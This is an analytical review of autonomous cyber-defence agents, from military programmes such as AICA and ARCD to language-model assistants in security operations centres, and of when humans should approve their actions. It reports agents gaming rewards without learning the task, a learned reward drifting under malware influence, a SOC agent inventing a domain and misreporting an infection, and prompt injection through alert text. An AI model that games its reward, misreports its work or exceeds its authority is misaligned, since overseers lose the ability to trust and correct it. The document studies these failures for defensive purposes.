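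Kott and colleagues consider a single vehicle, ship or drone whose computers enemy malware has, or may have, entered. The enemy may be jamming its radio, or the crew may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection, so specialists at headquarters can't help. They think it unrealistic to expect the crew to have the skills or time to fight malware, so the agent has to do most of the work alone.

Their main example is a parked vehicle undergoing maintenance. Malware hidden in the maintenance equipment copies itself to the computer that controls the vehicle. It then searches for the battle management system, which handles the crew's orders and status reports. An agent on the control computer detects the search, warns the agents on the other computers and triggers diagnostics. The malware still breaks into the battle management system and changes a configuration file, but the agent there detects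 that the change was unauthorised.

When the malware targets the radio, the agent on that system has already configured the radio to refuse such changes without higher privileges. The agents then isolate their systems from the vehicle's internal connections and start recovery, and the maintenance team finds the malware.

The agents fail to prevent the first two intrusions. Kott and colleagues expect this and design the agent mainly to detect and defeat malware that is already inside. The example is also easy because the vehicle is parked. If the agents isolated the battle management system during a mission, the crew could lose its orders and its view of where friendly forces are.

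### How a commander sets goals and limits

In this architecture, the agent applies the commander's goals when it chooses between plans. A planning component compares the problem with a set of possible actions and proposes one or more plans. An action-selection component ranks these by criteria such as cost, speed and risk. It checks them against the agent's current goals and constraints, removes parts that don't fit the situation and adds precautions. For example, the planner might propose deleting a suspicious program and restarting the navigation computer. If the goal is to keep the vehicle moving, the action-selection component could drop the restart.

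Rules of engagement, the military's orders on when and how its forces may act, set firmer limits. The agent may take destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, only on the computer where it runs. It may copy itself to another friendly computer only under exceptional conditions specified in advance.

While the agent is connected, a human or automated controller can observe and direct it, change its actions and update its software. On request, the agent must report data that helps the controller judge whether it is still trustworthy. When the agent loses contact, it plans and acts by itself under the same goals and rules, but nobody at headquarters can correct it.

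Supervision also conflicts with stealth, because frequent reports to a commander make the agent easier to find. Enemy malware will try to find and destroy the agent, so the agent has to hide and keep its messages inconspicuous. If the enemy is listening, the agent may have to stop cooperating with other agents even though the radio works.

Kott and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out a plan with a control centre, but they had not yet studied how. They acknowledge that the agent could "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent didn't act.

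Because malware keeps changing, the agent also has to learn. It could learn new signs of an attack or which countermeasures work. In one approach that Kott and colleagues outline, the agent also learns the reward function itself. The learned reward could drift away from what the commander wanted, and malware on the same computer could encourage this, for instance by pausing its attack every time the agent shut down the radio, until the agent came to treat a silent radio as a success. If the vehicle was out of contact, nobody at headquarters would notice the new goal before the agent acted on it. Fixed rules of engagement would limit the damage, provided the agent couldn't change those through learning too.

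### Six teams at Cyber Coalition 2022

Researchers tested an AICA prototype at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn in 2022. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023), a peer-reviewed conference paper, describes the experiment. Each of six teams had a network supported by a simulated micro-grid, a small local electricity system. The teams had to monitor the grid, complete a list of objectives and stop the other teams from completing theirs. Three teams, chosen at random, had the prototype.

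The researchers collected the teams' own reports and measured how long their systems stayed up. From the tests, they identified ways to improve the prototype's automated responses, its interaction with operators, and the design of future exercises. A trial of this size can give developers this kind of useful feedback.

Six teams are too few to show whether the agent improves defence. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six:

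$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

If the agent made no difference, the three teams that had it would still take the top three places by chance one time in 20, and the bottom three equally often. The lowest p-value a two-sided test on the ranking can give is therefore $2/20 = 0.10$, so even if the teams with the agent took the top three places, the result would not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

The teams were also working against each other, so their results weren't independent. If the agent took over some of a team's defence, the team would have more time to attack, which could lower the other teams' uptime and make the agent look better than it was. The self-reports came from people who knew whether they had an agent. Uptime measures only availability, so an agent that let an intruder keep spying on a running server would still score well.

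A better design would have every team play twice against the same outside attacker, once with the agent and once without, in random order. If all six teams did better with the agent, the p-value would be $2/2^6 \approx 0.03$, so the experiment could at least detect a consistent benefit without adding teams.

### Britain's plan for "Full Auto"

The British programme was much larger. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, funded Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) until March 2025. A contract document on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement website, describes agents that respond to intruders "without human intervention" as key to the programme's goal. Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led the agents' development, calls this "Full Auto" cyber defence in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* and reports more than 100 research tasks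 worth over £20 million.

The most detailed technical account is Miles, Farmer and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), a white paper for the Black Hat security conference. It was written mainly by contractors, with a co-author from Dstl.

| What the agents defended | Where the researchers tested them | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A network under a simple flooding attack | Simulator | Higher average reward than an expert's rules in about half of cases |
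| A convoy of supply vehicles | Simulator | Better than acting at random |
| A ship's propulsion and cooling controls | Simulator | Won over 95% of the time when they saw 75% of alerts |
| A small network with sensors, computers and a robot | Physical test network | Three responses to a real attack, all judged suitable |
| Battlefield networks that the agents had not trained on | Simulator | Better average reward after training on more networks |

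The learned agent did better than the expert's rules in only about half of cases. That looks more like a draw, though Miles and colleagues list beating rules-based defenders among their main findings. The agent's clearer advantage was easier upkeep. When the researchers added new defensive actions to the simulator, the agent quickly learned to use them almost perfectly, while updating the rules would have taken too much work even for this simple problem. The agent also coped with an accidental error in the network's configuration that the rules had missed.

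The test on the physical network comes closest to a live trial. The company Exalens built the agent, VIRA, to give "first aid" to equipment in the field until specialists can repair it. VIRA can carry out containment measures itself or recommend them to an operator who isn't a security expert.

In the test, the attacker installed a remote-control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess a login password. At each stage the agent blocked particular kinds of traffic from the attacking machine, but in two of the three it first dismissed an alert. Miles and colleagues judge the blocks suitable and don't discuss the dismissals. An operator watching live might have concluded from the first dismissal that the agent had missed the attack.

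### What military users tried

ARCD's researchers expected to need people to reach "Full Auto". Miles and colleagues write that safety-critical military systems will need human involvement to build trust, but that the work up to 2024 had concentrated on agents acting alone.

The company Tulpa then built a console for managing defence agents at different levels of autonomy. According to Frazer-Nash, its researchers interviewed more than ten military stakeholders about what users would need. The console lets people set an agent's policy before an incident, watch its performance, correct its behaviour while it runs and review its actions afterwards. An operator who saw the agent repeatedly isolating a healthy machine could correct it during the incident rather than wait for the next round of training.

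Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports that military users evaluated the prototypes and that the researchers explored how different autonomy modes could build trust. The company gives no results, so it is unclear which modes the users accepted, or for which actions. Tulpa's task was to produce a roadmap to "Full Auto", so the trials may have focused on winning users over, but they would also need to show when users were right to refuse.

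Frazer-Nash reports findings from an earlier test of explanations, which the companies BMT and Mind Foundry ran with people in cyber security. Participants saw the history of an incident and scores showing how much each input had influenced the agent's choice. They could use the background information to work out why the agent had acted. But they struggled with negative scores, which mark inputs that count against an action, and wanted a simpler overall explanation.

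Participants responded more positively when the listed inputs matched what they would have considered themselves, but they needed the explanation most when they disagreed with the agent. This is awkward for anyone who has to approve actions, because they may welcome an explanation that confirms their view and struggle with one that should change it. BMT and Mind Foundry concluded that explanations have to suit the user's role, relate to the mission and arrive in time.

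For VIRA, Exalens also planned to build in rules of engagement by "modulating" the agent's choice of actions. Frazer-Nash doesn't explain how this works. If the rules only make a forbidden action less likely, they protect less than the shields described earlier, which block it altogether.

### What the acceptance tests checked

The defence company QinetiQ tested agents that other contractors had trained, so developers did not evaluate their own work, although both sides belonged to the same programme. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025), a company blog post, describes a six-phase process for building up evidence on whether an agent works as expected, meets its users' requirements, and is robust, ethical, safe and secure. Evaluators repeatedly identify, estimate and report the main risks, then update the estimates.

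The agents went through increasingly realistic settings. They trained in a simulator called PrimAITE, and one project then moved its agents to an emulated network. QinetiQ built PalisAIDE, a set of virtual machines that represents a military scenario, to test how well agents perform after such a move. Frazer-Nash announced a five-day exercise against a single agent, the programme's first with human attackers.

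Average rewards weren't enough to judge an agent, as the CAGE 2 experiments also showed. Another ARCD contractor, Decision Lab, built a tool to distinguish agents that complete their task from those that only appear to. Some agents had steadily improved their average reward in training without learning to do the job.

QinetiQ has completed evaluations of several agents but hasn't published the results or the standard the agents had to meet. It lists "acceptance frameworks" among the work still to do before anyone deploys the agents. Evaluators can therefore tell a commander what an agent did in testing, but there is no agreed standard for how well an agent must perform before it may act without approval. Formal verification and runtime monitors could supply some of the evidence, but someone in the armed forces would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

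### From the simulator to a ship

Miles and colleagues report that by mid-2024, ARCD's trained agents had successfully defended networks of up to about twenty machines, while real networks can have hundreds or thousands. They also mention early results in which agents trained on nine machines won 88.4% of rounds on a simulated network of fifty, but say these still needed confirmation.

Changes to a computer network, as well as its size, can be a problem for a defence agent. Dudman and Bull (2025), of the ARCD contractor Riskaware, explain in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that a typical agent's neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs for each machine. If someone connects another laptop, the agent no longer fits the computer network and needs retraining.

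Their solution represents the network as a graph and condenses it into a fixed-size description. The agent then chooses between five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary software identifies that machine. In CAGE 4, these agents defended about as well as standard PPO agents and used their actions more efficiently. One agent could also defend several parts of the network that differed in size and layout.

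An operator could understand such an instruction much more easily than "action 173". But the software rates how compromised a machine is from only two kinds of alert, for malicious processes and malicious connections. If several machines have the same rating, it selects the first on the list. CAGE 4 provides no information for prioritising them, but on a ship the first machine might control the engines. An operator should therefore see both the general action and the chosen machine before giving approval.

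Real tools also fail in ways that a simulator may leave out. In one ARCD task, a contractor planted vulnerabilities on virtual machines and used software to find and repair them remotely. The scanner missed several of them, and the project ran out of time before completing the full repair process. An agent trained on perfect scan results would have relied on inaccurate information about these machines.

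The programme put trained agents on military hardware. BMT and Dstl installed them on a stand-in for the system that controls a Royal Navy ship's machinery, and Frazer-Nash believes this was a world first for automated defence of a military industrial control system. Dstl had to write a layer of software between the agents and the equipment to reduce the differences between the equipment and the simulator. VIRA went onto a Dstl drone, and the first field trials showed that it could connect to the system and respond. Getting agents to run on this equipment was an engineering achievement, but the published accounts do not show how often the agents defended it successfully or disrupted it by mistake.

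### Whether to wait for approval

The main argument for letting agents act alone is speed. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), the joint CSET and Turing Institute report, illustrates this with HermeticWiper, malware that Russia used against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published ways to recognise it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks. Lohn and colleagues argue that acting before the attacker succeeds matters more than discovering the attack quickly.

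The same example shows the limits of speed. HermeticWiper was still disabling computers at least a month later, long after defenders knew how to recognise it. An agent could have helped only on computers where someone had installed it and allowed it to act.

Revell's *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (2023), a poster from the ARCD programme, predicted that in 10 to 15 years people alone would no longer be able to handle the pace and volume of attacks on military systems. This may happen sooner, given how quickly AI models have since learned to complete long simulated intrusions.

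The argument for requiring approval is that a defence agent can itself do harm. If it restarts a ship's propulsion controls in a narrow channel because of a false alarm, it may cause more damage than malware would. An enemy who knew how the agent reacted could trigger the alarm on purpose. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on energy systems, adds that automatic defensive measures can affect other countries and escalate a conflict. It argues that current rules assume a person is central to each decision and lack safeguards for automatic defence.

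Supporters of speed reply that waiting can also get people killed, and that approval may be a weak safeguard. Kott and colleagues doubt that a vehicle's crew would have the skills to defend its computers, so the crew may not be able to judge an agent's proposal either, and no specialist can judge it for them when the vehicle is out of radio contact. Commanders could instead approve certain kinds of action in advance, as they do with rules of engagement.

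Those who want humans to approve the agent's actions can answer that rules written before a mission can't cover everything that happens during it. For example, blocking a connection may be harmless in port but dangerous during a landing. Even a crew member who knows nothing about malware knows when the ship is in a narrow channel, but the agent may lack that information.

A reward from ARCD makes it possible to put rough numbers on this choice. In the convoy project, the agents receive 5 points for each vehicle that arrives on time with its cargo, 4 if it arrives late with its cargo, 2 if it arrives without cargo, and none if it never arrives. Suppose that waiting for approval makes a vehicle late. Let $q$ be the chance that an agent acting alone makes a mistake that stops the vehicle for good, and $p$ the chance that the attack does so during the wait. If the cargo is otherwise safe and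 the person always decides correctly, waiting is better when

$$4\,(1 - p) > 5\,(1 - q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.2 + 0.8\,p$$

If waiting carried no other risk, approval would be worthwhile only if the agent made such a mistake more than 20% of the time. With a 25% chance of losing the vehicle during the wait, the threshold rises to 40%.

Speed does better with these numbers partly because a lost vehicle scores zero. If the planners scored it as −15, perhaps because its crew might die, the threshold without a waiting risk would fall from 20% to 5%. People who agree on how reliable an agent is can therefore still disagree about approval. No published trial seems to have measured either $p$ or $q$ on a live military system.

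Narrow blocks like VIRA's are good candidates for advance approval because they are fairly easy to undo. Restarting a ship's engine controls is not a good candidate unless the crew has already lost those controls. Lohn and colleagues recommend matching an agent's authority to the risk of its decisions, and note that some situations don't need autonomy because speed isn't the problem. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes an official plan that starts with AI assistance and reaches only semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

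Cyber defence without human involvement can also be slow. In one ARCD project, a defence agent built on GPT-4 won 90% of its rounds on a simulated ship system without any special training. One aim of the follow-up project was to reduce the delay in the agent's responses.

### Why the US weapons directive doesn't settle it

The US Department of Defense updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that weapons have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

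None of this applies to a cyber-defence agent as such, because the directive's scope section excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) drew attention to the exclusion. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had also excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

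The directive therefore neither requires approval for a defence agent's actions nor permits the agent to act without it. The directive's scope is hardest to define on an armed drone, where it can cover the autonomous weapon but not a defence agent on the same computers. If that agent deletes a file or restarts a computer that the weapon depends on, it could change how the weapon behaves. Tests of the weapon under realistic conditions would reveal little about this effect unless the defence agent was running during them.

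## Language-model agents in security operations centres: who investigates and who approves

Most companies have analysts on duty who can judge an agent's proposals, whereas a warship may not. In a security operations centre (SOC), a language-model agent so far mostly investigates, and a person decides what to do. This works while the agent produces a few reports an hour, but not once it proposes more actions than anyone has time to read.

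### One alert, from detection to reversal

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how SOCs usually divide work among three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 triages new alerts, judging whether each is real and how serious it is. It passes difficult or severe cases to tier 2 for deeper investigation and repair. Tier 3 searches for hidden intruders and handles major incidents.

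*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the Companion, an agent that gathers information about security alerts in a large university's security operations centre. If an alert reports that a device on the network has contacted an address linked to malware, the Companion looks up that address in reputation services, then searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it. It uses network records to find which device held that internal address at the time, and a register to find the device's owner. Each search depends on the result of the one before. Without the agent, an analyst spends much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next.

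The Companion then drafts a report with a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) and a recommendation. It takes no further action because all its tools are read-only.

An agent with more authority could propose isolating the laptop, which would cut it off from everything except the security team's tools. A useful proposal would name the laptop and its owner, list the evidence and explain how to reverse the action. Once the analyst approved it, the agent would send the order and check that the isolation had worked. If the owner then explained that the traffic came from a class exercise, the analyst would restore the connection within minutes, but a student who had been taking an online exam would still have lost the exam.

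### Written instructions in place of a reward

A language-model agent gets its goals and expertise as text, in the form of a system prompt (standing instructions read before each task), playbooks and reports on past cases, rather than by training on a reward function for the network it protects. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) explain that this is possible because language models have broad knowledge from their training, whereas agents that learn by reinforcement make fast tactical choices but struggle with context and unfamiliar networks.

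The Companion's system prompt specifies the order in which to try tools, when to drop a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report. Analysts could write their own versions and switch between them. Some analysts check every outside address before looking at the internal logs, while others identify the machine first and stop once they find an innocent explanation for the traffic.

An analyst can read such a prompt, disagree with it and change it before the next alert. This is an advantage over the CAGE 2 reward, in which the penalty for a restore implied a judgement that nobody had written down. But a prompt can also leave trade-offs unstated. "Avoid disrupting teaching unless the threat is serious" doesn't specify how many lectures may be lost to deal with a stolen password. Someone also has to read each log to decide whether the agent followed the instruction, whereas a reward function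 gives every log a score. Past cases can omit the reasons for a decision, as when a closed ticket is marked "benign" with no record that the analyst knew the student.

The model also reads text in which attackers can plant instructions, such as file names and web addresses in an alert. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen cite a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that combine access to secrets, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He recommends removing one of the three. An agent that investigates alerts can hardly work without the first two, so its designers have to restrict the third. The Companion runs on a local model, and Banstola and colleagues report that no internal addresses or names leave the network. But it can search the web, so that protection depends on what it puts in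 its queries.

The firmest limits on the Companion come from its tools. It can call only a fixed set of functions, and the software checks the arguments of every call. If none of these functions isolates a laptop, which an engineer can confirm, neither a badly worded prompt nor a planted instruction can make the agent isolate one.

Writing expertise into readable prompts also creates a security risk. Banstola and colleagues couldn't publish their prompts because they show which sources the SOC consults and when it gives up on a lead. An attacker could use them to find the SOC's blind spots.

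### What analysts ask a language model

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier and simpler arrangement, analysing 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the work.

The analysts mostly wanted to know what a command did (31% of queries), improve a piece of writing (22%) or understand code (11%). They asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh, Tariq and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves.

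Another possible reason the analysts asked GPT-4 for few verdicts is that they knew it seldom had the information needed to judge an alert. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. They might have asked for more verdicts from a model with access to the logs.

Of the 45 analysts, 34 used the model little, while one sent about 600 queries. The study didn't measure speed or accuracy, so it shows what analysts thought worth asking but not whether the answers helped them catch intruders. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* announces a follow-up that combines two years of data with the analysts' own accounts.

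### 108 tickets at a university

The university study comes closer to testing whether analysts accept an agent's judgement, because the Companion had access to the logs and gave a verdict on every ticket. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the SOC for about fourteen months and built the Companion around the work they saw. From the end of April 2026, experienced colleagues could choose to use it. By the end of July, six of them had run 108 tickets through it, with three of the six accounting for 100.

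Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report the analyst finally filed. Analysts reused all or part of the text on 91% of tickets, agreed with the verdict on 67% and kept the recommendation on 69%. The last figure overstates how often analysts accepted the agent's recommendations, because it includes benign drafts, which contain no recommendation to reject. Analysts kept the recommendation in 36 of the other 70 drafts, or about half.

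The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious | Recommended action removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts often knew something the agent could not look up. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets they closed as benign came from one rule, which fires when a machine uses a certain tunnelling service. A single alert of this kind looks odd, but the analysts knew that students on this network routinely set up such tunnels. The laboratory games left out this kind of knowledge.

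Analysts changed recommendations only by removing the proposed action, which they did on 34 tickets. They also accepted all 38 benign verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, or the analysts may have trusted it too readily. Nobody independent re-examined the tickets, so it is unclear which. Closing a real intrusion as benign is the most damaging mistake for a SOC, and the evidence is weakest on this point.

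Adoption depended on how easily analysts could check the evidence. In the first four weeks, analysts closed only three tickets with the Companion, because it reported its findings as text and they didn't want to repeat every search to check them. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

Screenshots rule out one kind of error, because the model handled only text and couldn't fake an image of a web page. But it could still misread what it found. One alert linked to a page about known malware only as background, and the Companion wrongly reported that the malware was on the machine. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant. On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered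 this by asking where the domain had come from.

Analysts also changed drafts less when they had written the system prompt themselves. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98% with their own prompts and 70% with the original one. Layout probably explains some of the difference, and analysts who wrote their own prompts may already have liked the tool more. The similarity scale is also misleading, since even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%.

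Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. Two of them closed tickets in a median of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes. They had guessed beforehand that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes and 10 to 20 minutes by hand, respectively. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with a guess of 8 for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. The saving is plausible, but the percentages depend on users' memory of how long tickets took by hand, because nobody timed similar tickets without the agent. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that rigorous evidence on the costs and benefits of language models in SOCs is still limited.

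### When the person holds the agent back

Local knowledge helps only if the person passes it on. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026) followed 41 participants, mostly students, through a 24-hour contest of security puzzles. They could consult an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages.

Most participants had expected to work by trial and error with the assistant, but they most often pasted in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". Users who reported more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those who reported less. Players who knew more about security told the assistant what they suspected and which results looked odd, while those who knew less gave it little context and then followed a wrong idea for a long time.

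The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same models, and the best of these would have come second among the human teams. The study concludes that people's prompts and gaps in knowledge were the main bottleneck. These probably contributed, but the agents also ran commands directly and had up to three attempts at each puzzle, whereas people ran suggested commands themselves and reported the output back to the assistant. Better tools may therefore explain some of the difference in performance. The expertise ratings were also self-reported, and expert users may have chosen tasks they could judge more easily.

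Context also mattered in defensive planning. Sarjakivi and Moilanen gave language-model agents the orders for Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which 17 national or multinational teams defended a fictional country's systems. They tested five versions of a planning agent on three models. Three people who had led teams in the exercise scored the plans.

The best plan scored 7 out of 10 and came from a version given relevant background that the researchers had selected by hand. With GPT-5, that version also got full marks for deciding which systems to protect first, while all the others left systems out or made some up. When the researchers passed its plan to another version for improvement, the second version focused on partly invented technical details and dropped the full list of what to defend.

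The agents were poor at staffing, proposing teams that were on average 85% smaller than those in the exercise. The most successful teams in the exercise were 23% smaller than average, which suggests that real teams may be too large, but that difference is far too small to justify the agents' proposals.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that agents can significantly speed up planning as long as people check the results. They didn't measure speed, so their comparison is better evidence for the need to check. They reconstructed the human teams' choices from reports written after the exercise, and the experts didn't score those plans. Each AI plan was the best of three attempts, and no team carried one out. A commander therefore can't tell from a score of 7 whether the agent plans better or worse than a human team. The result does suggest dividing the work so that people choose the background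 material, the agent drafts a list of priorities, and people decide who does what.

### Deciding which alerts need a person

If people can't look at everything, someone or something has to choose what they see. An agent that learns to defer makes this choice itself, based on past cases for which it has both its own decisions and those of analysts. Let $e_A(x)$ be the chance that the agent gets alert $x$ wrong, $e_H(x)$ the chance that the analyst does, $L(x)$ the cost of a wrong decision, and $c$ the cost of the analyst's time and of the delay. Asking the analyst is then worthwhile if

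$$L(x)\,\big(e_A(x) - e_H(x)\big) > c$$

The agent's own uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to when it should ask an analyst. Handing over the tunnel alerts made sense because the Companion was unsure and the analysts knew the answer. But if an alert concerns an encrypted file that nobody can open, the analyst may be as likely to be wrong as the agent, in which case asking only wastes time. It is worse when the agent is wrong but doesn't report uncertainty. When the Companion mistook a background link for an infection, it returned a verdict of "malicious" rather than "uncertain", so an agent that deferred only when unsure would have gone ahead without asking.

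Learning $e_H(x)$ also requires knowing when analysts were right, which can be hard to establish. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts worked through the same unsorted queue of 2,000 alerts and escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of them, respectively. Their agreement was barely better than chance. An agent that treated the first analyst's decisions as correct would learn to defer on very different alerts from one that learned from the third.

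### Approval by consequence

A SOC can also let agents take narrow, easily reversible actions on their own and require human approval only for actions that could have wide or lasting effects. Sarjakivi and Moilanen compare this to delegating to a junior colleague, where the manager considers how much error and delay the decision can tolerate, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether other safeguards could limit the damage.

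For the university, such a policy might look like this:

| Action | Who could suffer from a mistake | How to undo it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs or look up an address | Nobody | Nothing to undo | Agent |
| Block one outside address for an hour | People who need that site | The block expires | Agent, with a log entry |
| Isolate one laptop | Its user | Reconnect it within minutes | Agent, with a message to the user and the analyst |
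| Disable an account that several servers use | Everyone who relies on those servers | Re-enable it and restart what failed | Analyst |
| Wipe a server | Its users, and investigators who need the evidence | Restore from backup, but the evidence is gone | Analyst and the server's owner |

Suppose the agent proposes isolating 200 laptops a day, and an analyst needs three minutes to review each case. Reviewing them all takes ten hours, which is longer than one analyst's shift. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and nobody reviews its decisions, it isolates four laptops a day by mistake. Even if review catches all four, it takes two and a half hours per mistake avoided. Review is worthwhile only if a wrongful isolation does more harm than losing that much of an analyst's time.

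Analysts make mistakes too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a defence in which an analyst correctly confirms 90% of real threats. As the share of alerts that the analyst reviews rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst dismisses some real threats that would otherwise have led to action.

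The model's figures imply that its analyst lets through about 5% of false alarms. If the same analyst reviewed the 200 isolations, they would probably catch all four mistakes but also reject about 20 of the 196 correct isolations, leaving about 20 infected laptops connected. These accuracy figures are assumptions, and a good analyst with three minutes per case might do much better. Still, a review that avoids four interruptions could easily allow more harm than it prevents.

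Requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences avoids most of this reviewing. If ten of the 200 laptops belong to people whose work can't wait, such as doctors on call, reviewing only those takes half an hour. The rule also needs a limit on the total number of isolations without approval, because an agent that isolates laptops one at a time could otherwise cut off a whole department. With a limit of 20 an hour, the twenty-first would need a person's approval.

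*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, instead classifies 29 SOC functions by how much thought, attention and coordination they demand, and proposes four kinds of agent with different levels of autonomy. It rates carrying out a security action as a strong candidate for automation, but leaves choosing the response to people who have time to think. This is a sensible way to reduce workload, but the effort an action takes is a poor measure of the harm it could do. Disabling a visitor's account and disabling the account that runs the payroll each take one click, though the second could do far more damage. The scheme is a proposal, with no trial results to show how it works in practice.

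The EU's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including by understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. High-risk systems include safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Many SOC agents will therefore probably fall outside the oversight requirement. An agent that also controls a power plant's equipment, or monitors employees' behaviour for their employer, might be covered.

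### Replaying the attack before approval

When a wide-reaching action still needs a person's approval, the quality of the decision depends on what the approver can see. An agent may propose twelve lines of firewall commands, and few analysts could tell from reading them whether the commands would stop the intruder or cut off the accounts department.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed defences by replaying the original attack on an emulated company network that runs the real software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers. One language-model agent suggests a defence, another turns it into device commands and a third criticises the result. The system then compares how far the attack gets with and without the defence, and checks that machines can still reach each other and the internet.

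Across 1,782 attempts on three networks, involving attacks such as ransomware and data theft, 46.7% of the proposals hindered the attack and passed the connection checks. For a single agent with the same model and tools, the figure was 10.7%. Frydman and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the improvement to splitting the work between specialised agents and the rest to the rounds of criticism.

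More than half of the better system's proposals still failed, so an analyst who approved them because the explanation was convincing would often have been wrong. Replaying the attack would show the analyst which steps no longer worked. But the standard for success is low, because any reduction in the attack's progress counts and the connection checks consist only of a basic signal between machines and a request to a website. A proposal could meet this standard and still stop the payroll software from reaching its database.

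The replayed attacker also follows a fixed script, even when the new defence blocks it. A real intruder would look for another route, as the attackers in the Vanderbilt experiments did once they could learn. Frydman and colleagues exclude such attackers and leave people to install the defences on a working network. An approver would therefore have good evidence about the replayed attack, but would still need to ask the owners of important services what else might break.

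### What weakens approval over time

Approval requests can become one more queue of alerts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern and describes analysts who are already overloaded with alerts, many of them false. Reading each request carefully helps protect the network but makes a tired analyst fall behind, so the analyst may approve requests without checking them properly in order to keep up.

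The triage experiment in which three analysts disagreed so widely gives an idea of how fast people can end up working. Four analysts made a total of 13,798 decisions in two sessions each of about 45 minutes, which is less than two seconds per alert. At that speed, an analyst would get through the 200 laptop isolations in about five minutes instead of ten hours, and the SOC's records would show 200 human approvals either way.

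Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It was clear in the security competition, where most participants had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it. During the contest they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's commands, and typically sent back the output 23 seconds after the suggestion. The puzzles' author reviewed some of the logs and thought that players were doing little more than passing text between the assistant and the computer. The players were under time pressure and using machines where a mistake did little harm. Analysts might check commands more carefully on a company network, although they are also under time pressure during an intrusion.

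The university analysts were more sceptical. When they could reject a recommendation, they did so about half the time, and Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that over-trust was less of a problem than feared. But conditions favoured caution, because only experienced analysts had access, management hadn't officially approved the tool, and each analyst signed the final report. The researchers wonder whether analysts would stay this cautious if the tool were officially adopted.

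Their figures also suggest that even careful approval can't catch the intrusions an agent misses. An analyst who reviews a proposal can stop a needless isolation, but when the agent calls an intrusion benign, there is no proposal to review. To check for these misses, a SOC could give a random sample of the cases the agent called benign to analysts who hadn't seen its verdict, and add a few staged intrusions to measure how many the agent and the analysts miss.

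Loss of skill is harder to observe because it shows only when the agent is unavailable or wrong. Near the end of the university study, the agent's most frequent user said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That shows dependence after about three months, but the study didn't test whether the analyst had become worse at working alone. The analyst also said that the agent left more time for going into depth, which could just as well build skill.

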